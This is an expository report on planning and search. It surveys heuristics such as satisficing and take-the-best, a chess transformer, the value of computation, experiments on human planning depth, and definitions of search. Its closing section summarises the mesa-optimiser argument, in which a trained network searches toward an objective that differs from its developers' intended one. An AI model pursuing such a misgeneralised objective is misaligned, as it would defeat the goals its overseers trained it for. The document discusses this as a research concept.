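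*In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) defended universal plans as a way to save time by using more storage. *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (Ginsberg, 1989) distinguished plans that cover every situation from plans that store the results of earlier planning for only some situations. The counting argument is a problem only for the first kind, and only if the task has no structure that a small circuit could use.

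Chess has more usable structure than Ginsberg expected. The 270M transformer gives a move in any legal position, often a good one but not always the best. Ginsberg's point about extra thinking has held up better, since Leela's policy network gained 566 Elo points in Ruoss and colleagues' tournament with 400 simulations per move.

### Why a compressed table must generalise

At four bytes per parameter, the 270M transformer takes up about 1.1 gigabytes. Storing its 15.3 billion training estimates separately, at seven bits each, would take about 13 gigabytes. The network is too small to store them that way, so it has to use the same parameters for many positions, which works only if those positions have something in common.

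The network trained on only about one in 2 × 10^34 of the chess positions Shannon estimated to be possible, so most positions in a new game are new to it. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in training, yet the network solved 95.4% of the puzzles, which memorisation can't explain. Networks with 7 million or more parameters did begin to overfit when they trained on only 10,000 games.

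Training on more varied positions improved performance. Ruoss and colleagues normally included each position once in the training data. When they repeated positions as often as they occurred in real games, common openings became much more frequent, and a small network's puzzle score fell from 83.3% to 49.9%.

A learned policy can fail to generalise to unfamiliar cases even when the rules hardly change. In Fischer random chess, which shuffles the starting order of the pieces on the back row, the 9M transformer's rating against programs was 1,539, down from 2,054 in ordinary chess. The larger networks were not tested and might have coped better. An alpha-beta program would need a new starting position and slightly different castling rules, though its evaluation function might also be less accurate in unfamiliar positions.

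A network's outputs can also be meaningless for inputs its training never covered. The action-value network was trained only on legal moves. When it had to choose from all 1,968 moves, it picked a legal one in 0.5% of ordinary test positions, compared with 99.5% for the imitation network. During play, a separate program supplies the list of legal moves, so this weakness doesn't affect its play.

Changing the training data can improve one skill and damage another. Miłosz and colleagues trained a copy of the *Chessformer* network on puzzle solutions alone. Its accuracy on new puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its playing strength fell by 258 Elo points. Puzzles contain a winning tactic, which most positions in a real game lack.

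## Simple decision rules in human choice

People also make many choices without planning ahead, and psychologists have proposed explicit rules to describe these choices. Each rule is only a few lines long, so it is easy to see which information it uses and which it ignores.

### Satisficing

Economists traditionally assumed that a rational person knows the available options, can put a value on every outcome, and picks the option with the highest expected value. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon objected that there was no evidence that people do, or even can, make such calculations in complex situations.

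Simon's alternative became known as satisficing. A person sets an aspiration level, considers options in the order they arrive, and takes the first one that meets it. In Simon's example, someone selling a house regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Suppose buyers offer $13,500, $14,200, $16,000 and $25,000, in that order. The seller accepts the third offer and never hears the fourth. A rational seller would prefer $25,000 if both offers were available, but Simon noted that sellers often have to accept or refuse each offer before the next arrives.

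The seller doesn't need to know how many offers will come or how likely each price is, and only has to judge whether an offer is good enough to meet the aspiration level. A higher level means a longer wait on average. If each offer independently has a probability p of meeting the level, the seller hears 1/p offers on average, or 20 if one offer in 20 is good enough. People can adjust the level with experience, but finding the best level is harder because it requires weighing the gain from waiting against its cost.

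### Take-the-best

Satisficing stops a search through options early, and take-the-best does the same for a search through facts about two fixed options. In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) proposed take-the-best as a model of how people judge which of two things is higher on some scale, such as size or price. People use cues, which are facts that tend to go with a higher value. A cue's validity is the share of correct answers it gives among the pairs in which it favours one side.

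Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009), in *Homo Heuristicus*, break the heuristic down into three rules:

1. Search rule: look up the cues in order of validity, starting with the highest.
2. Stopping rule: stop at the first cue on which the two options differ.
3. Decision rule: choose the option that this cue favours.

If no cue separates the options, the person guesses. Suppose someone wants to know which of two invented German cities has more inhabitants. The validities below come from Gigerenzer and Goldstein's data on the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 people.

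| Cue | Validity | City A | City B | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Once hosted an exposition | 0.91 | No | No | Continue |
| Has a major-league football team | 0.87 | Yes | No | Stop and choose A |
| Is on the Intercity rail line | 0.78 | No | Yes | Not looked up |
| Has a university | 0.71 | No | Yes | Not looked up |

Using take-the-best, the person looks up four of the eight facts and chooses A. Tallying, which counts the cues in favour of each option, gives B by two to one, and weighting the cues by their validity also gives B, by 1.49 to 0.87. The results differ because take-the-best decides on the first cue that separates the options, however many weaker cues favour the other option.

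A highly valid cue can still be of little use if it separates few pairs. The most valid cue in the data, whether a city is the national capital, is never wrong, but it separates only 82 of the 3,403 pairs, those that include the capital. The university cue separates about half of all pairs.

A person using take-the-best searches through information without imagining any future state, like the doctor who classes heart attack patients as high or low risk.

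### The contest with multiple regression

Multiple regression is the standard statistical way to combine cues. It finds the weights that minimise the squared errors on known cases, and allows for overlap between cues. Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared it with take-the-best on the German cities, using simulated people who recognised different numbers of cities and knew different shares of the cue values. On average, take-the-best gave the right answer for 65.8% of pairs and regression for 65.7%. Take-the-best looked up 5.9 cue values per pair, while regression used all 20, counting whether the person recognised each city.

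The regression weights came from fitting the true populations of the cities in the questions, so this contest didn't test prediction of new cases. Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1999) ran that test in *How Good Are Simple Heuristics?*, using 20 data sets, ten of them from a regression textbook. One question was which of two Chicago high schools has the higher dropout rate. They fitted each method to half of the data and tested its predictions on the other half.

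| Method | Cues looked up, on average | Correct on the known half | Correct on the new half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Tallying | 7.7 | 73% | 69% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression fitted the known cases best but predicted the new ones worst. Gigerenzer and Brighton recall that when they asked audiences to guess the result beforehand, experienced decision theorists consistently expected take-the-best to do five to ten percentage points worse than regression.

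### Why ignoring information can help

Gigerenzer and Brighton explain the result by splitting the error of a prediction method into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is how far the method's average prediction, over all the samples it might have learned from, is from the truth. Variance is how much its predictions change from one sample to another. Suppose one method has no bias but a variance of 100, and another is off by 4 on average but has a variance of only 25. Apart from noise, which is the same for both, the first has an error of 100 and the second an error of 4² + 25 = 41, so the biased method predicts better.

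Flexible methods tend to have low bias and high variance, because they fit accidental patterns in the sample as well as real ones. In one of the 20 data sets, a regression must estimate weights for ten cues to house prices from just 22 houses. Take-the-best needs only each cue's direction and the cues' order by validity.

Take-the-best also ignores how the cues depend on each other. In the example, the football cue has a validity of 0.87 over all pairs in which only one city has a team. But the person uses it only when the earlier cues haven't separated the cities, and it might be more or less reliable for those pairs. A "greedy" version of take-the-best recalculates the validity of each cue for the pairs that remain. It fits known data better, but Gigerenzer and Brighton report that it predicted new city populations worse. Each recalculation relies on fewer pairs, which raises the variance.

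Ignoring these dependencies doesn't always help. Gigerenzer and Brighton tested both versions in two artificial environments. In the first, the cues were uncorrelated and take-the-best had no bias, but the greedy version still predicted better. In the second, every cue tracked the answer as closely as possible, and take-the-best predicted better. Variance explained almost all of the difference in both cases.

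The amount of data matters too, since variance shrinks as samples grow. In *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, Parpart, Jones and Love reanalysed the house prices and found that take-the-best beat regression after 20 training comparisons but lost to it after 100.

Less knowledge can also help when failing to recognise something is itself a cue. Gigerenzer and Goldstein found that when 26 Chicago students recognised only one of two German cities, that city was the larger one about 80% of the time. A person who recognises half of the cities and knows nothing else about them will recognise exactly one city in about half of all pairs. Choosing that city as the larger is right 80% of the time, and guessing on the remaining pairs is right 50% of the time, for a total of 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 65%. A person who recognises every city but knows nothing else about them can only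 guess, and scores 50%.

### Heuristics as extreme priors

Parpart and colleagues accept that heuristics can beat regression, but deny that heuristics succeed by discarding information. Bayesian inference combines the data with a prior, which expresses what a person expects before seeing the data. A strong prior keeps the estimates close to those expectations. Ordinary regression in effect has no prior, so small samples influence its estimates too much.

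Tallying comes from a prior that pulls all the cue weights towards zero. If the person already knows which direction each cue points, the weights shrink as the prior gets stronger and become more equal relative to each other. Only their relative sizes affect a choice between two options, so in the limit the person just counts the cues that favor each option.

Take-the-best needs a different prior, one that acts on the overlap between cues. Parpart and colleagues built a model that makes a separate prediction for each cue, and each prediction can also use the other cues. The prior penalises using other cues. With no penalty, every prediction matches that of ordinary regression. With an infinite penalty, each prediction uses only its own cue, with a weight of 2v − 1 for a cue of validity v. The model then follows the strongest prediction. For the two invented cities, the exposition cue gives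 0, the football cue gives 0.74 in favour of A, and the rail and university cues give 0.56 and 0.42 in favour of B. The football cue is the strongest, so the model chooses A, as take-the-best does.

Models between the two extremes, which use all the data but give some of it less weight, predicted best in all 20 data sets for both kinds of prior. When the directions of the cues were known in advance, even the version with almost no prior beat tallying, so some of regression's earlier failure came from getting a cue's direction wrong.

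This is a good reason to reject the strongest claim for heuristics, that a mind with unlimited time would gain nothing from a more complex strategy. It is weaker evidence against using them in practice, because a person would still need a way to find a suitable strength for the prior. Parpart and colleagues also leave open whether the brain can carry out the intermediate calculations or uses heuristics as an approximation that takes less computation.

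### Whether people follow the rule

People do not necessarily use the rules that predict well. In two laboratory experiments published in 2003, most participants looked at just part of the information, but only a third behaved consistently with all three of take-the-best's rules.

More recent experiments point to something between take-the-best and a weighted sum. Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist*, built a system in which language models propose theories of choice, design experiments to separate them, and revise the theory that does worse. In ten online experiments, 250 people chose between two products based on yes-or-no ratings from experts of known reliability. The best theory that the system found weights each expert by

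weight = validity^k,

where the exponent k differs between people. If k is 0, all experts count equally, which is tallying. If k is 1, the weights are the validities themselves. A large k gives take-the-best. For four experts with validities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, an exponent of 5 is already enough, because 0.9^5 = 0.590 is more than the other three weights combined (0.574), and each later weight also exceeds the sum of those after it.

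Jagadish and colleagues then tested the theory on an older experiment with these four validities. The average squared difference between the predicted and actual share of people choosing each option was 0.038 for the new theory, 0.054 for the plain weighted sum, 0.076 for take-the-best and 0.078 for tallying. A rival theory, in which people switch between take-the-best and a weighted sum from one choice to the next, had done worse in the ten online experiments.

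Take-the-best did worse still with graded ratings, such as four out of five, because it ignores how large a difference is. Participants did consider the size of a difference, but the same difference mattered less to them at the top of the scale. When one product led by 1 to 0 on one rating and the other led by 5 to 4 on another, participants chose the first 58% of the time. Jagadish and colleagues had registered this prediction before collecting the data.

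In a follow-up, *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) searched for theories using choices simulated by Centaur, a language model trained on the results of 160 psychology experiments. The best theory keeps part of take-the-best. A person goes through the cues in order of validity and can stop at one whose difference stands out from the others. If none does, the person adds up all the weighted cues. On ten experiments with real people, the theory's average squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.110 for take-the-best. These figures correspond to errors of about 14 and 33 percentage points in the predicted share of people choosing an option.

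These results are weaker evidence about choices made from memory, which take-the-best was meant to explain. The participants saw every rating on the screen, so they had little reason to stop searching early.

### Recognition and calculation in chess

Simon thought that chess players also satisfice. A player looks for a move that leads to a clearly won position, checks the opponent's replies, and tries another move if any reply spoils the plan. Simon estimated that eight moves by each side allowed about 10^24 continuations in two middlegame positions, and found that this method reduced them to fewer than 100. The method relies on knowing which moves are worth trying and which positions are clearly won.

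The Dutch psychologist and chess master Adriaan de Groot had studied this kind of knowledge by asking players to think aloud. In *Thought and Choice in Chess*, first published in Dutch in 1946, he reported that grandmasters chose better moves than strong amateurs but did not consider many more moves or look much further ahead. However, grandmasters were clearly better at rebuilding an unfamiliar position after seeing it for a few seconds, which they could do almost perfectly.

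In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) repeated the memory task with a master, a good club player and a beginner. After seeing a position from a real game for five seconds, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the pieces were placed randomly, all three remembered only a few. The master's advantage therefore came from recognizing familiar groups of pieces, which Chase and Simon called chunks, not from better general memory. Later studies with more players found that masters keep a small advantage even in random positions.

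Chase and Simon proposed that a master knows tens of thousands of such patterns, and that recognising one brings a plausible move to mind. The master could then play that move without searching, or use it to guide a search, much as AlphaZero uses its policy network.

Holding and Reynolds (1982), in *Recall or Evaluation of Chess Positions as Determinants of Chess Skill*, briefly showed chess players random positions and then asked them to find the best move. Stronger players remembered no more of the pieces than weaker players did, but they chose better moves. Familiar patterns can't easily explain this, since the positions contained few of them.

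Other researchers have tried to separate recognition from calculation by limiting thinking time. *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search in Time-Constrained Expert Problem Solving* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) examined Garry Kasparov's games against four to eight strong opponents at once. Kasparov had far less time per move than in a tournament but played only about 100 Elo points below his usual strength. Gobet and Simon concluded that recognition contributes much more than search. *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance* (Burns, 2004) similarly found that results in blitz games accounted for up to 81% of the variation in players' overall ratings.

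Neither finding rules out a role for calculation. A 100-point drop lowers a player's expected score against an equal opponent from 50% to 36%, and a strong player may be able to calculate a good deal even in a few seconds. Burns's figure concerns the ranking of players, which could stay the same even if everyone played much worse. In *Visualization, Pattern Recognition, and Forward Search*, Chabris and Hearst (2003) looked at the quality of the moves instead. They used a chess program to find mistakes in grandmaster games and found more and larger mistakes in rapid games than in games at normal speed.

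In *The Role of Intuition and Deliberative Thinking in Experts' Superior Tactical Decision-Making*, Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues (2012) made the most direct comparison, between a player's first idea and final choice, by having players think aloud about chess problems. Experts' first moves were better than weaker players', as the recognition theory predicts, but both groups improved on their first move by thinking longer, on easy problems as well as hard ones.

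## Deciding how much to search

Thinking longer helped the chess players in Moxley and colleagues' study, but eventually another minute improves the choice too little to be worthwhile. In most of the programs described so far, a programmer decides in advance how much to search, for example by fixing the number of simulations AlphaZero runs per move. A decision-maker can also decide case by case, searching further when that is likely to help and otherwise using a quick rule.

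### The value of computation

Around 1990, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed treating each step of thinking as an action with its own costs and benefits. The benefit comes from the chance that the step will lead to a better choice. The value of a computation is

E[value of the best option after the computation] − value of the best option now − cost of the computation,

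where E means the average over everything the computation might reveal.

Suppose option A is worth 10, and option B is worth either 4 or 12 with equal chance. B is worth 8 on average, so someone who has to choose now takes A and gets 10. Someone who first finds out what B is worth takes B if it is worth 12 and A otherwise, and gets 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 10 = 11 on average. Finding out B's value raises the expected result by 1, so it is worth doing only if the search uses up less than 1 unit of value.

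The gain depends on how widely B's value might vary, even if its average stays at 8.

| Possible values of B | Expected result without finding out | Expected result after finding out | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or 9 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| 4 or 12 | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| 0 or 16 | 10 | 13 | 3 |

In the first row, B's value is uncertain, but A is better either way, so finding out B's value is useless. Examining the leaves that alpha-beta pruning skips would be useless for the same reason.

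Most thinking gives only an estimate, which is worth less than the exact answer. Suppose B is worth 4 or 12 and a quick analysis identifies the right value 80% of the time. When the analysis favours 12, B is worth 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 4 = 10.4 on average, slightly more than A's 10, so the expected gain is 0.2, compared with 1 for the exact answer. If the analysis is right 75% of the time or less, it gains nothing, because A is at least as good a choice whatever the result.

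### The cost of deciding whether to think

Working out the value of a computation is itself a computation. Suppose the effort of finding out about B subtracts 0.9 from the gain, leaving a net gain of 0.1. If working out that net gain subtracts another 0.2, the decision-maker would have done better to take A immediately. Deciding whether to work it out would require a third computation, which also takes effort, and so on without end.

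The calculation can also be much larger than the original problem. Psychologists at Princeton and elsewhere published experiments in 2022 that used a puzzle in which a cartoon spider crosses a web in three moves. Each of 16 points on the web hides a gain or loss of 5 or 10, and the player can uncover points before moving the spider. The spider has only eight possible routes, but the best point to uncover next depends on what the player has already seen, and there are more than four billion possible patterns of revealed rewards.

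To end the regress, a decision-maker has to use some rule without first calculating whether it is worth using. A programmer can choose the rule beforehand, or a person can learn it from experience. The work of finding it is then spread over many later decisions, as in amortised optimisation. Russell later developed this approach under the name bounded optimality, in which the goal is to find the best program a given machine can run, instead of the best possible decision at every step.

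One common rule is to value each computation as if the decision-maker had to act immediately afterwards, and to stop when no computation is worth the effort. This one-step estimate is much easier to calculate, but it can stop the search too early. Suppose option A is worth 10 and option B is the sum of two hidden parts, each worth 2 or 6 with equal chance. Finding a 6 in one part only raises B's expected value to 10, level with A, so someone using one-step estimates would value checking either part at zero and never start. Yet if the first part is 6, checking the second has an expected gain of 1. Starting the search therefore gains 0.5 on average and takes 1.5 checks on average, so it is worthwhile whenever the effort of a check is worth less than a third of a point.

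Other rules don't estimate the value of computation. A person can stop at the first plan that is good enough (Simon's satisficing), when the best plan leads the next best by some margin, or after looking a fixed number of steps ahead. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek et al., 2026) describes plan-until-habit, in which the planner searches a few steps ahead and then uses values learned from past experience in place of further search. The planner extends a line only if the expected improvement in its choice justifies the delay. Simulations reproduce several findings about people, including shallower planning under time pressure and a gradual shift to habit with training.

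### Whether people think longer when it helps

If people take the value of computation into account, they should spend more time on decisions that thinking can improve. Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues (2025), in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, tested this on more than 12 million online games. They used the chess engine Stockfish to estimate how much better a player's move would be after a deeper search. Players thought longer in positions where a deeper search would help more, and this relationship was closer for stronger players.

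The players needn't have calculated this benefit, since they would show the same pattern if they only recognised the kinds of position in which thinking usually helps. Thinking time also doesn't show which moves a player considered, or in what order.

Researchers designed the spider puzzle to make that order visible. In the first experiment, 95 people played 25 rounds each. They clicked on points to uncover them, and each click brought a three-second delay. They could uncover only points next to the start or next to one they had already uncovered. The researchers then calculated the best possible clicking strategy for a given cost per click.

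With the same number of clicks, the best strategy would have earned only 0.92 points more per round than people did, and random clicking would have earned 4.94 points less. People explored a route that currently looked best on 81.5% of clicks, compared with 51.7% for random clicking. They were more likely to stop when the best route was good and when it was well ahead of the next best, though they gave less weight to the size of the lead than the best strategy does.

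A second experiment, with 298 people, changed where the large gains and losses were. Each person chose between four separate paths of five steps.

| Where large gains and losses could be | Best way to search | What people tended to do |
|---|---|---|
| On the first step | Check the start of every path | Switch to another path after one click |
| On any step | Follow whichever path looks best | Continue if the first value was good |
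| On the last step | Follow one path to its end | Continue along the same path |

People who changed in this way were not following one fixed search habit. In a third experiment people could click anywhere, and those who knew that the largest values were at the end usually looked there first. When the values were equally large everywhere, however, people strongly preferred to start near the spider and work forwards, although this was no more informative. On 92.4% of clicks, they had already uncovered the point before the one they chose, compared with 75.5% for the best strategy.

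The experiments don't explain how people find such good strategies. One-step estimates matched people poorly, both in points earned and in predicted clicks. People may learn effective stopping rules through practice, since they knew how the rewards were distributed and saw their score after every round. The display also kept every uncovered value visible, so planning in the head may be much less efficient.

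### How planning depth changes with practice

Practice can also change how far ahead people look. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, studied this in four-in-a-row, a game like tic-tac-toe on a 4×9 board with about 1.2 × 10^16 unfinished positions. They couldn't observe the players' search, so they used a computer model to infer it from the players' moves. The model scores positions by counting patterns such as three in a row, and repeatedly extends the sequence of moves that looks best for both sides. Like people, it drops unpromising moves and sometimes overlooks a pattern. Planning depth is the length of the best sequence it has found when it stops.

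Thirty people played against computer opponents in five sessions. Their estimated planning depth rose by about one ply between the first session and the last, even though they played faster. Their ratings rose by 90 Elo points. The researchers attributed 36 of these to deeper planning and 46 to overlooking fewer patterns. The players' judgement of how much each pattern matters got slightly worse.

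Search depth also increased among 1,000 mobile app users over their first 100 games. These users did get better at weighing the patterns, perhaps because they started out worse at it than the laboratory players.

These findings bear on the dispute about whether chess experts rely on recognition or calculation. In a memory test, stronger four-in-a-row players were better at reconstructing the patterns that matter for evaluating a position. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that experts take in these patterns more quickly, so they can evaluate more positions in the same time and search deeper. If so, better recognition makes each step of search faster, which makes more steps worth taking.

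To test whether the depth measure reflects the amount of computation, van Opheusden and colleagues gave another 30 people 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Estimated depth was about 0.6 plies greater with 20 seconds than with 5, as expected. But the players were no stronger with more time, apparently because they also overlooked more patterns. Deeper search reliably makes game programs stronger, though with diminishing returns, whereas people can lose the benefit through lapses of attention.

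The absolute depths are less certain than the changes in depth. The model fits people best with a depth of four to six plies, which is more than players report and more than most earlier studies found. The estimates are high partly because the model stops searching at random, often long after its choice has settled. When the researchers made it stop once further search was unlikely to change the move, the estimates fell, but depth still increased with expertise. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the written reasoning of language models averages under two plies in the same game.

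### Playing a game for the first time

Someone new to a game hasn't yet learned which patterns matter, so deep search is slow and unreliable. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied such beginners, with over 1,000 participants and 121 board games. Most of the games were unfamiliar variations on tic-tac-toe, with different boards, opening moves or winning conditions.

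The Intuitive Gamer, a model of a beginner, looks one move ahead. It scores each legal move by how much it helps complete a line, how much it blocks the opponent and how close it is to the centre. It then picks a move at random, with higher-scoring moves more likely. To judge whether a game is fair, it simulates about six games against itself this way and looks at who wins.

In one study, 238 people read the rules of several games and estimated how likely the first player was to win and how likely a draw was. Collins and colleagues compared these estimates with those of several models.

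| Model | Share of variation in people's judgements explained |
|---|---|
| Random moves | 47% |
| Intuitive Gamer, one move ahead | 81% |
| Expert Gamer, about five moves ahead | 65% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 60% |

The judgements of half the participants explained 82% of the variation in those of the other half, so no model could be expected to do much better than the Intuitive Gamer. The Intuitive Gamer also evaluated about 500 times fewer positions than the Expert Gamer. People's judgements were sensible too, explaining 62% of the variation in the results of perfect play across the 78 games where Collins and colleagues could estimate those results.

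People also seem to search shallowly when they have to choose a move. *People use fast, flat goal-directed simulation to reason about novel problems* (Collins, Zhang et al., 2025), an earlier version of the paper, describes a study in which 302 people played unfamiliar games against each other, each game only once. Over 9,892 moves, the Intuitive Gamer typically gave the move a person chose about 1.7 times the probability that the Expert Gamer did. The Intuitive Gamer did less well in games where completing a line loses, and late in a game deeper models predicted moves about as well as it did. By then there are fewer legal moves, so looking further ahead takes less work.

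The Expert Gamer also evaluates positions differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of search depth. But the Intuitive Gamer itself matched people's judgements of fairness less well when it searched about three moves deep.

### Planning when outcomes are random

Planning achieves less when outcomes depend partly on chance. In *Environmental stochasticity reduces human planning effort*, Lei, Olieslagers and colleagues (2026) tested whether people respond by planning less. Participants moved down a triangle of treasure chests, choosing left or right at each step and collecting the number of points written on each chest they reached, from 1 to 9. Three experiments, with 100 people each, added different kinds of randomness. In one, some chests gave a random number of points instead of the number shown. In another, the numbers further down could change after each move. In the third,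 players sometimes moved in the opposite direction from the one they chose.

Planning becomes less valuable when labels are unreliable. If a chest's value is unrelated to its label with probability q, two chests whose labels differ by 4 points differ in value by only 4 × (1 − q) points on average. At q = 0.75 this is 1 point, and at q = 1 the labels provide no information.

People thought less before their first move as randomness increased. From no randomness to the maximum, thinking time fell by about 47% with unreliable labels, 39% with changing numbers and 37% with reversed moves. But they didn't adjust perfectly, because they tended to move towards higher numbers even when every label was meaningless.

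People can think less without searching less deeply. In the models that best predicted people's choices, players looked equally far ahead at every level of randomness and valued each path as if nothing random could happen. Only their sensitivity to differences in value changed. In this kind of model, a player with high sensitivity might choose a side with a two-point advantage 88% of the time, but a player with a quarter of that sensitivity might choose it only 62% of the time.

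The same research group had previously concluded instead that people planned fewer steps ahead. *Uncertainty affects planning effort, but not plans* (Lei and Ma, 2024) reported this after letting planning depth vary between conditions while keeping sensitivity fixed. The preprint *Human planning in stochastic environments* also reported falling depth. When Lei and colleagues later compared the two explanations, changes in sensitivity predicted choices better than changes in depth. Thinking times are therefore firmer evidence of reduced effort than any estimate of depth from this task.

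Uncertainty can also come from not knowing how a situation works. Extra thought may then be useful because it can reduce that uncertainty. However, Harhen (2026) found in *Structure inference in complex environments improves from childhood to adulthood* that children and adolescents, like adults, planned further ahead when they were more confident in their understanding of the environment.

### Can a choice of costs explain anything?

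Resource-rational accounts treat people as making the best use of limited time and mental effort. An obvious objection is that nobody can observe the cost of a thought directly, so a researcher can choose whatever cost makes the behaviour look rational. In the example with options A and B, the theory can fit either choice by assigning a cost below 1 to someone who finds out about B and a cost above 1 to someone who doesn't. If people search in an odd order, the researcher can add a cost for searching in any other order.

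Something like this happened with the spider puzzle. The best strategy didn't explain why people preferred to work forwards, so the researchers added a preference for forward search and suggested that other orders take more mental effort. They then ran a fourth experiment, in which 93 people planned road trips and looked up hotel prices. The resource-rational model predicted people's searches best, but only with the added preference; without it, a simple breadth-first search predicted them better.

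A researcher who estimates a person's cost per click must use that same number to predict which points the person uncovers, in what order, and when the person stops, so the estimate has to fit more than one choice. In the spider and road-trip experiments, the researchers tested each model on rounds they had not used to fit it. The resource-rational model beat flexible combinations of simpler heuristics in seven of the eight environments, counting the versions with the forward preference. The preference also led to the prediction that people would break it more often when doing so was more useful, and the road-trip planners did.

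Researchers can also measure or change costs. Russek and colleagues estimated the cost of a second of thinking in online chess, and a simple model using that estimate reproduced some broad features of how players spend their time. In a dissertation on human planning, Felso gave the model several separate costs, which improved its fit and could account for some seemingly poor planning. The objection is about this kind of flexibility. But Felso also manipulated people's planning costs in an experiment, and could reliably recover the cost they attached to planning deeper for around 70% of them. For the rest, a good fit is weak evidence that the estimated cost is real.

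## Definitions of search

So far in this report, search has meant generating several options or futures, evaluating them and choosing by the result. This definition is clear enough for a chess program whose code lists moves and scores them, but it is less useful for a trained neural network, because nobody wrote the network's procedure and its parameters have no labels such as "option" or "score". Researchers studying whether such networks search have therefore proposed more exact requirements. Some concern structure (how a system works inside) and others concern behaviour (what it does).

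| Criterion | Requirement | Structure or behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit objective | The system searches internally for options that score high on an objective it represents | Structure |
| Selection | It can produce and evaluate options, and only the final output matters | Mostly structure |
| Run-time computation | It works out the choice for the case at hand, and more computation can improve the choice | Structure for the first half, behaviour for the second |
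| Comparison | It compares several options or lines of play instead of following one | Structure |
| Retargetability | The same machinery can serve a new goal | Both |
| Causal dependence | The evaluations of the options determine the choice | Structure |

### An explicit objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known definition in AI safety. It calls a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Whether a system qualifies depends on the algorithm it runs, not the result it produces. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser, though the person who designed it was, because that person searched through possible designs. A model that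 learns the correct output for each input separately, like a lookup table, can't be an optimiser either, however good its answers are.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses a structural definition because training, which is itself a search through possible parameters, might produce a network that also searches. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimiser. Its objective could differ from the one its developers trained it on. For example, an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red may have learned to look for doors or to look for red things. If the doors were then blue, an agent that searches for routes to red things would be good at reaching red objects but would miss the doors.

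This argument depends on the assumption that a system that searches will pursue its objective coherently in new situations. Hubinger and colleagues thought the assumption reasonable, but said it was unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives. They also conceded that "optimiser" has no general and precise definition, which makes it hard to check whether a given network is one.

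Part of the difficulty is that their definition relies on the word "searching". NicholasKees and janus (2022) argue in *Searching for Search* that people can name clear examples of search but don't know what defines the general class. Behavioural definitions of optimisation don't settle the matter. Under one of the most popular, by Alex Flint, an optimising system moves predictably towards a small set of target states from many starting points, despite disturbances. Applied to the computation inside a network, this definition seems to include an ordinary image classifier, which few people would say searches, because the classifier ignores noise and reduces a huge variety of pictures to a few labels.

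### Selection and control

*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) objects that "optimiser" covers two different things. In selection, a process can try any option, find out how good it is and then try another. Trying one option doesn't change the quality of the others, and only the final output matters. Simulated annealing, a standard optimisation method, works this way. In control, a system gets only one path. A heat-seeking missile uses sensor readings to steer, but it can't fly several routes and keep the best.

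A controller can be sophisticated without searching. A thermostat stores a target temperature and corrects departures from it. A guided missile may also have a simple model of its target's motion and use a formula to calculate its steering. Such a missile has a goal and a model of the world, but it doesn't meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition because it never searches through alternatives.

The boundary of search depends partly on the resources needed to evaluate each option. Suppose a program has 60 seconds to choose from 1,000 options. If each evaluation takes 0.06 seconds, it can check them all and pick the best. If each takes one second, it can check only 60, so it has to choose those 60 well. If each takes more than a minute, it can't finish even one and must choose using whatever else it knows. Demski argues that as the resources needed for each evaluation go to infinity, selection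 turns into pure control.

Demski considered several ways to make the distinction sharper and found a counterexample to each.

| Proposed boundary | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Selection has perfect information about each option, and control doesn't | A game program selects moves using rough estimates, while a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller |
| In control, earlier choices change later options | A gambler choosing among slot machines with fixed odds faces the same options every time, but still has to live with each result |
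| In selection, only the end result matters, while in control every result along the way counts | Natural selection is selection, although it seems to work continuously, like control |

Many systems combine selection and control. A chess program can't take back a move in a real game, so as a player it is a controller. To choose each move, it tries and discards many others in its search, which is selection. The search also has a control problem, because time used to evaluate one position can't be used on another. AlphaZero's formula for picking the next move to examine is a solution to that problem.

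Demski came to suspect that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system, from the inside and from the outside, more than they are two kinds of system. If so, whether a chess program selects depends on whether the choice in question is the move on the board or the next position to examine.

### Search in a map and in the territory

The researcher John Wentworth also distinguishes search in the territory, which compares the actual objects, from search in a map, which compares representations of them. Suppose someone has a pile of rocks and wants the one closest in mass to a reference weight without being heavier. They could search in the territory by comparing the rocks on a balance, always keeping the best so far. They could also search in a map by weighing every rock, entering the masses in a spreadsheet and running the same algorithm on the numbers.

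Making a map takes extra work, which is worthwhile when the map has many uses. With the same spreadsheet of masses, a person can find the heaviest rock or a set of rocks with a certain total mass. The map also introduces new errors, since the scale may drift or the person may pick up the wrong rock at the end. And it contains only what someone thought to record, so a spreadsheet of masses can't help to find the most beautiful rock.

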